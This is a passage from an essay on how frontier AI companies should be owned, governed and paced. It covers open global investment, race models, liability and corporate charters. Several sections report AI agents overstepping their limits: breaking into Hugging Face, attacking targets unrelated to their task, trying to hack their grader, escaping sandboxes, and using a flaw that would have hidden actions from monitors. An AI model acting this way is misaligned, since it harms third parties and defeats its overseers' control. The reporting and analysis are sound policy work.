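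Bostrom's own proposal is open global investment, or OGI. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government. People and governments worldwide could buy shares in the companies, and the host would promise not to seize those shares. The companies would also strengthen their internal governance, and states could add international agreements where possible. He presents OGI as an imperfect plan for the years before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His argument for it has three main premises.

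He starts from the premise that property law is old and tested, whereas a charter written for AGI might first be tested in the middle of a crisis. American courts protect companies from their own government. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War. But the law protects a company's ownership of its property better than its right to decide how that property is used. In June 2026, Anthropic still owned Mythos and Fable, but a government directive kept customers from using them.

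Foreign shareholders have more reason to worry. During the First World War the US government seized the American business of the German company Bayer and auctioned it off. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Chinese investors would know both precedents, and they would most need the promise to hold in the kind of conflict that led to them.

Bostrom suggests ways to make the promise more credible. A company could put some of its data centres abroad, or several countries could hold cryptographic keys that keep the American data centres running. If ten countries held keys and the data centres needed signed messages from seven, any four countries could shut them down by withholding theirs. That might well deter a seizure, but no court or company has tested such an arrangement. Each added assurance would also make OGI less a matter of ordinary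 property law.

The next premise is that wide shareholding weakens the motive to seize a company or race against it. People rarely want to confiscate something they partly own, and a foreign rival that shares in the profits has less to fear from losing. But suppose Chinese investors held 20% of the leading American developer, which Bostrom gives as a possible upper limit for one country. They would receive their share of the profits even if China also ran its own project, and that money would not make up for military inferiority. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably keep racing and claims only that they might do so with less urgency.

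The premise is more convincing within the host country, since rich and influential shareholders would certainly fight a confiscation. They might also fight safety rules, because a law that delays a product lowers the share price too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump as bristling at anything that might hinder an industry he views as an engine of the stock market. Wider ownership would give more people a reason to agree with him.

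Finally, Bostrom argues that OGI could happen soon because it is close to what already exists. That was a fair description in 2025 and is more accurate now. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering on 18 November at $83 a share. It offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, and more than 97% of them were new, so the proceeds went to the company. It raised more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project without asking any legislature for money. The Business Times calls this the first listing by a major frontier developer and expects OpenAI to follow as early as 2027.

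The listing supplied the part of OGI that companies and investors wanted anyway. No government has promised not to nationalise an AI developer, and no international framework requires developers to be careful. In September the main American companies signed an accord with Trump on safety audits, but AP notes that it is voluntary. OGI is easy to begin, but it may stall at this stage, with open investment in place and the oversight still missing.

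### Is share ownership fairer than citizenship?

People often assume that a government project would represent more people than a company. Bostrom challenges this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line up the world's population from those with least to those with most and plot the share that each successive part of the line holds in total. If B is the area under this curve, then

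G = 1 − 2B.

Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. Suppose they share control of a national project equally and everyone else has none. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of the line and then rises straight to 1, which leaves a thin triangle underneath. Its area is ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so

G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

To estimate inequality under OGI, Bostrom starts with the Gini coefficient of world wealth, which is about 0.89. Nobody has directly measured the figure for share ownership, but he puts it between 0.90 and 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth (the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares but about 35% of all wealth). On these numbers, world share ownership is very unequal, but less so than an American national project. He adds that governments would tax some of the profits and spend them on people who own no shares.

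The same method gives a different answer for a project run by several countries. When a fraction p of the world shares something equally and the rest have none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. Bostrom's range for OGI is therefore equivalent to 8–10% of humanity sharing everything equally. The United States and the European Union together have nearly 10% of the world's people, so a joint project between them would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.90. Adding Japan, Britain and Canada lowers it to about 0.87. By Bostrom's measure, then, open share ownership is more equal than an American project but less equal than a joint project of a few rich democracies.

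His estimate also assumes that people would own AI companies in the same pattern as they own shares in general. Founders, staff and early backers usually hold much more. If they own a fraction s of a company, and the rest of its shares follow a pattern with a Gini coefficient of 0.91, the total is approximately

G = 1 − (1 − s) × 0.09,

because the insiders are a negligible part of the world's population. At s = 0.5 this gives 0.955, and once the insiders own more than about 53%, the company is more unequal than the national project.

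Anthropic is hard to place on either side of that line. If the company is worth the roughly $1.5 trillion that investors were discussing in the autumn, the November offering covered only 5–6% of it. Earlier holders own nearly all the rest, but they include Amazon and Google, which themselves have millions of shareholders.

Owning shares is also different from having control. Bostrom's plan allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each, an illustrative figure. If founders held 1% of the company in such shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Large asset managers cast many of the votes on ordinary shares. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25% of the votes in large American companies. He compares these managers to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many others, but voters choose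 representatives for their policies and can remove them, while most people choose an index fund for its low fees.

The Gini comparison is a reasonable guide to who would receive the money but a poor guide to who would be in charge, because a national government is more than property that its citizens own equally. Courts can stop it, newspapers can sue it for documents, and an opposition can win the next election. Foreigners have few of these protections, as Bostrom points out, and even citizens may lose them if the project is secret. But under American OGI, the US government could still ban a product or halt development, so Americans could vote as citizens as well as through any shares they held.

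### The founders' windfall

Some early readers of Bostrom's paper objected that it would legitimise the fortunes of AI companies' founders and first investors. In their view, these people made everyone less safe by starting or speeding up the race, and a good system shouldn't reward them with the largest share of the gains. One reader had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic for this reason. Part of the objection is that rewarding such gambles encourages people to take more of them.

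A defender of OGI can reply that founders and investors acted under the existing rules, and that confiscating their shares afterwards would damage the property law the plan depends on. The government could still tax their gains heavily, as long as the rate stayed well below 100%. How much this would help depends on the tax. An extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion, one example from the discussion, would apply to almost no AI fortunes.

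Another suggestion was for governments to buy only existing shares, so that their money would not pay for faster development. That would help a little, but heavy demand for existing shares raises their price, which lets the company raise money more cheaply by selling new ones. Other readers objected to the whole comparison because every option in it ends with somebody building AGI. Bostrom's plan lets a government halt development until a company meets safety standards, but it gives the public no say in whether to begin.

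### Who should own the companies?

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Before Sanders introduced the bill, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that taking the stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. If courts agreed, that would support Bostrom's confidence in property law. The government could still nationalise the companies by buying them, but that might cost trillions of dollars.

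The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had discussed a much smaller step, giving the government 5% of the company, and wanted other leading developers to do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each would receive about $6.

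A 5% stake would give the government very few votes but would give it an interest in the share price. According to Avcioglu, Trump has called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing" and said he should have asked for more than the 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the government acquired in 2025. A president who thinks like an investor may hesitate to order a pause that would cost the fund billions.

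Governments can separate dividends from control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals to give citizens non-voting shares that pay dividends, and to give governments "golden shares" that allow a veto when public safety is at risk. A government with only a golden share would lose no dividends by blocking a release. Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that took over a dam and power plants after Congress refused to let Henry Ford have them.

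In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed government control without ownership. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued rules, and then require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and gives the bill little chance of passing the Congress of the time. The Democrats' victory in November may have improved its prospects somewhat.

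The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. The comparison fits a model that could help design a pathogen, but hundreds of millions of people use AI for ordinary work. A state that owned every frontier model would also decide the terms on which newspapers and opposition parties could use them.

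Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every technological revolution, especially in information and communications, has brought similar calls for political control. That is a reason to examine such calls sceptically, but the people selling earlier inventions did not usually warn that their products might end civilisation, as some AI companies do.

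### Joint oversight by several governments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has doubts about private control himself. In a November 2025 interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and agreed that nobody had elected him. In September 2026, he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that when people asked him why a private company and not a government was building this technology, he agreed that it was strange.

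When the interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then said he was unsure about handing it over, but favoured oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments.

Handing over control is very different from accepting oversight, because joint owners could dismiss Amodei, while overseers might only be able to inspect his models. His offer also requires little of him for now, since no such combination of governments exists and he expects that creating one would take years. He has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If both estimates are right, the companies will have made the most important decisions before the governments are ready. Still, he has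 named a condition under which he would give up some control, and others can hold him to it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a US-led international forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that follow them, according to TAG24's *OpenAI considers US government ownership stake*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree on guardrails through the G20 group of large economies. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, Marr supports the aim but points out that it would need both the United States and China, and that Trump is not interested. The United Nations has even less leverage. Its human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained in November that a select few govern AI "in an almost mediaeval way", according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. He had written to the companies to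 ask for better safeguards.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, has the most practical of these plans. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article, he sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI and proposes an international standards body instead. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It checks whether governments regulate their banks properly, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and publishes lists of governments that don't. Banks elsewhere then avoid doing business in those countries. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards.

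An AI version could require outside safety tests, ban models that pose serious biological risks and demand strict supervision of AI that improves itself. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article, reports that Trager thinks governments could set it up in months, because it would need only a summit declaration and no inspectors inside companies.

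The plan would leave companies in charge of development and ask governments to supervise them to a common standard, which is fairly close to the joint governance Amodei described. It would work best on countries that need to buy AI from abroad. A small country on a money-laundering list loses access to foreign banks, so it has a strong reason to reform. The United States and China build their own frontier models, and the United States also controls many of the chips that other members would want, so the body could put the least pressure on the two countries whose companies matter most.

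## What do profit and rivalry do to a company's caution?

Every plan that leaves development with the companies, including Trager's, relies on managers to be careful where no inspector is looking. Most managers probably want to be careful. But they have investors to repay and rivals a few months behind, and either pressure can lead a well-meaning company to take risks that the rest of the world would rather it avoided.

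### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose a developer could test a new model for another month before releasing it. The delay would cost the firm 5 in lost sales and cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would do 10,000 worth of harm to the public, so the delay is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to society. But the firm is worth only 100. If a court made it pay for the accident, it would go bankrupt, and its shareholders would owe nothing more. The delay therefore saves the firm an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the 5 it would lose in sales.

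Stricter liability would not help here, because the calculation already assumes that the court takes everything the firm has. Economists call a firm that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. A manager who delays anyway costs the shareholders 4. Shareholders may forgive one delay, but a company that delays every month has less to spend on research than its competitors, so the most careful companies may fall behind first.

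A bigger firm has more to lose, which is a point in favour of large companies. If the firm were worth 2,000, the delay would save it an expected 20, so paying 5 would be worthwhile. But a bigger firm usually also loses more sales when it delays. If the cost rose in proportion, to 100, the delay would again cost the firm five times the expected saving.

Delaying a training run is especially expensive for a developer that rents its compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was ready, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic owes this rent even if it delays a training run, though it can use the machines to serve customers in the meantime.

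### A race between several teams

Even a firm with no competitors would face the problem above. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition adds to it. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

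A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take a team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, including itself. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, se/μ = 1/n, which gives

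s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is larger than en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

Adding teams raises the risk of disaster because each team is less likely to win without cutting safety, and so has less to lose by cutting it. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

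Information can raise the danger too. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, which is just low enough that the second team gains nothing by trying to overtake it. A leader far ahead can afford to be completely safe, while one barely ahead can afford almost no precautions. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 2:

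| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

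Frontier AI is closest to the right-hand column, since developers publish test scores and the leaders are months apart. But the percentages depend on assumptions that fit AI only loosely. There is one prize in the model, whereas the second-best AI company can still earn billions. Every precaution is assumed to slow a team down, though a safer AI system may also be a better product. The teams in the model choose once and can't make agreements. Only the winner is assumed to be able to cause a disaster, which is optimistic because a company that is behind can also have an accident.

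The model is also more relevant to business than the word "enmity" suggests. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, its shareholders end up with nothing whether a rival wins or their own product causes a catastrophe. Limited liability therefore puts e close to 1 for them, even if the companies' managers are friends.

The model is also hard to reconcile with the case for competition. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge, but mergers would leave customers with fewer suppliers and concentrate power.

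### What makes caution pay

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. Suppose the month of testing in the first example would also catch a fault that had a 20% chance of driving away customers worth 50. Catching it saves the firm 10 on average, so the firm delays for commercial reasons, which also protects the public from the rarer accident. This works only when the same test catches both problems, because a precaution that matters only in a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe brings in no customers.

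A bad reputation can also spread from one company to another. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose a delay costs one firm 5 and lowers the chance of an accident that would destroy five firms worth 100 each by one percentage point. The delay saves the industry 5, which covers its cost, but it saves the firm that delays only 1. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to want common rules, but also to let others delay first.

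Liability gives victims a claim on the firm, up to the value of what it owns. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges people could sue over harm its models cause. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken this liability, but he also rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The first example suggests that he is right on both points.

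Recruitment may be a stronger incentive, because skilled researchers can choose among several rich employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

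The summer of 2026 was a fair test of whether customers punish carelessness. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was the company that struggled that quarter. Although OpenAI might have grown even faster without the breach, few customers seem to have left over it.

### The commitments before the breach

Both companies had already made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

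In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model's rule for a leader, s = Δ/e, in which a larger lead lets the company take more precautions.

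A reasonable defence of such clauses is that if a reckless rival has already released something equally dangerous, one company's restraint may put it at a serious disadvantage and protect nobody. But the clauses also let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest, and each company judges for itself whether a rival has released something that dangerous.

### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses after it

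In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he was alarmed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would cover that on paper, but the valuation would soon fall if the company had caused such damage.

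On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

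OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to harm and partly a precaution, because the company had early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. OpenAI had promised to slow or stop whenever it found a risk unacceptable, and it presents the pause as proof that it keeps this promise. But outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what it had stopped, and some research continued.

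Anthropic also acted that summer after its models had done things they shouldn't have, though its incidents were less severe. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it wrote that it had halted outside computer-security evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed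 these flaws before resuming training.

By then, outsiders could see somewhat more of OpenAI's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a trial review in which METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the July breach was far from the only incident.

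OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any public release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. Anyone could confirm that OpenAI gave up the launch it had planned for October, because the model never went on sale, but only the company had seen the results that led to the decision. The delay may have been short, since Epoch AI's staff were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

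### What employees asked for

More than a thousand people who build these systems have said publicly that their employers can't slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter released in July, carried 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. By November, the United States had agreed to an incident hotline with China, which is useful but doesn't give anyone a way to slow down.

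Jacob Coxon put the complaint more bluntly when he resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he didn't call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon said, according to Fortune (2026).

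Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. His sincerity is easy to believe because he gave up that money, but that doesn't show whether his estimate of the danger is right. His departure also shows a weakness in relying on recruitment as a safeguard, because if the most worried researchers leave, the companies' remaining staff will be less worried on average.

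Four days later, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

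Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for market share and investors' money should not set their own pace, and that Anthropic was winning the race just as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Suspicion of his motives is reasonable, but it would apply to the head of a company in almost any position in the race, since a slowdown can preserve a leader's advantage or give a trailing company time to catch up. Amodei's interests are therefore a better reason to have someone else enforce the pace than to reject his advice.

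### A delay with no accident behind it

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

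Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which would set it apart from most of the summer's pauses. Anthropic also gave up some capacity to advance its models, moving more than 100 technical employees from that work to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the extra work helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

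In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true from a company's point of view, since a company that leads by three months would lose almost half its lead by giving up six weeks.

The public gets much less. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. His median estimate is that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all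 white-collar work by about four.

Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are medians from a model with a lot of uncertainty, but the race model would predict the contrast with Anthropic's own 14 days, because a company can accept a longer wait if its competitors have to wait too.

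Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Evaluators inside the company could in principle confirm both dates. The author believes there was some real delay, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

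Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had already held back its Mythos model from February to June that year and, Amodei says, probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Both decisions count against the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone, but they don't show that a company would slow down if that might make it lose the race.

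### Does a careful company help by staying at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders believed that they could make the whole industry safer by building the technology themselves. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a leading company shows that a precaution is practical, publishes its methods and attracts talent, and its competitors then copy the precaution. He admits that leading gives the company more influence but also speeds up the field.

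Some people in the industry make a simpler argument, which Fortune describes as the theory that no rival will be as responsible, so the careful company had better get there first. Amodei says he doesn't mean this. Both arguments lead a company to stay at the frontier, but supporting Amodei's takes evidence that rivals become safer, while supporting the simpler one takes evidence that the careful company wins.

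Some invented numbers show what each depends on. Suppose that without the careful company, whoever wins the race has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The careful company would have only a 10% chance, but by joining it makes the others hurry, which raises theirs to 35%. If q is its chance of winning, the total risk becomes

10q + 35(1 − q) = 35 − 25q,

which is below 30 only if q is more than 20%. If the others also copied its safety methods and their risk fell to 28%, the company would do good even if it never won. But if its own risk was really 30%, joining would make things worse unless it was certain to win, and even then it would only break even.

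Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic is careful enough. He writes that its example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as improve their safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. He adds that if a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, it has less reason to push for first place.

There is some evidence of copying, but not much. OpenAI agreed in September to match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, which is the kind of imitation Amodei predicts. The evidence that Anthropic speeds up its rivals is mostly indirect, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other repeatedly, and it is hard to believe that each would have moved as fast without the other.

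Amodei thinks that slowing down enough to gain even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But he also estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even a one-year delay would use up that lead, so a careful company at the frontier can't gain the time he wants unless export controls or an agreement slow down China too.

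## Can a company's charter and board hold it to a public purpose?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He could change his mind, and a successor might not share his commitment. Whether anyone could then overrule the chief executive depends largely on the company's charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and who elects its directors.

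### Who can overrule a chief executive

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the board of directors with one vote per share, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders can't dismiss a chief executive themselves, but they can elect directors who will. Apple and Amazon work this way. *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era* (Michelotti, 2025) lists the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock among Apple's biggest shareholders, with 8.76% and 6.94%, far more than its chief executive held.

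Many technology founders avoid this with super-voting shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10, with ten votes each, and other people own 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to choose the directors who could dismiss the founder. But the other shareholders bear 90% of any loss in the company's value.

In general, a founder who owns a fraction f of the shares, with k votes each, has this share of the votes:

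kf / (kf + 1 − f)

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs just over one-eleventh of the stock, or 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes. The founder can lose that majority if the company sells new shares to raise money. If the company in the example sold 20 new ordinary shares, the founder would have 100 of 210 votes, or 47.6%.

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have shares that carry ten votes each. Michelotti reports that Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta and that Larry Page and Sergey Brin have over 50% at Alphabet. Zuckerberg's share of the votes takes only about 13% of Meta's stock. A proposal he opposed would get less than 40% of the votes even if every other Meta shareholder supported it. Alphabet also issues shares with no votes, so it can raise money and pay staff without weakening its founders' control.

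SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave its founder, Elon Musk, even more protection when it listed in June 2026. The publisher Tim O'Reilly writes in the Hindustan Times that Musk kept roughly 85% of the votes. Only a vote of the share class that Musk controls can remove him, and he can pass those shares to his heirs through trusts. Buyers of the ordinary stock had to give up their rights to a jury trial and to sue as a group. O'Reilly fears that an AI system developed under an unaccountable leader will have worse values than one from an accountable company. He offers no evidence for this, but his objection to Musk's legal position doesn't depend on it.

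A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The form doesn't determine who elects the directors, so a single founder could control such a company completely. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and each has added an outside body that elects directors, a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

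| Structure | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who elects the directors | Who can sue over a public purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company | Board | Shareholders, by shares owned | Usually nobody |
| Founder-controlled company | Board, in theory | Founder | Usually nobody |
| Public benefit corporation | Board | Shareholders or founder, depending on the share classes | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
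| Company under a nonprofit | Board | Nonprofit | State attorneys general, through the nonprofit |
| Company under a trust | Board | Trustees, for some or all seats | Depends on the trust agreement |

### Why almost nobody sues

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware lets only shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance purpose and profit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so any large pension fund could qualify. If an AI agent disabled a hospital, people who rely on it might sue for the damage, but they could not sue the company for breaking its promise to benefit humanity.

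The shareholders who can sue have little reason to, because most of the harm falls on other people and winning would usually make their own company less profitable. They would probably lose anyway, because the statute protects any decision that directors made on good information and without a personal interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Directors who released a model after reading a reassuring safety report would easily pass that test. Directors also rarely have to pay damages, so a shareholder can normally hope for no more than a court order to change course.

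Shareholders can also remove the public purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let them turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one by a simple majority vote, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

Charities have a stronger enforcer in the state attorney general, who can go to court on the public's behalf if a nonprofit misuses its assets or abandons its purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, which gave officials in Delaware and California a say over its future that they don't have over Anthropic's.

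### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for compute, and the nonprofit's board kept full control of it. Investors had unusually little formal power. None of them had a vote, including Microsoft, which eventually committed about $13 billion. Under the nonprofit's 2018 charter, its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity.

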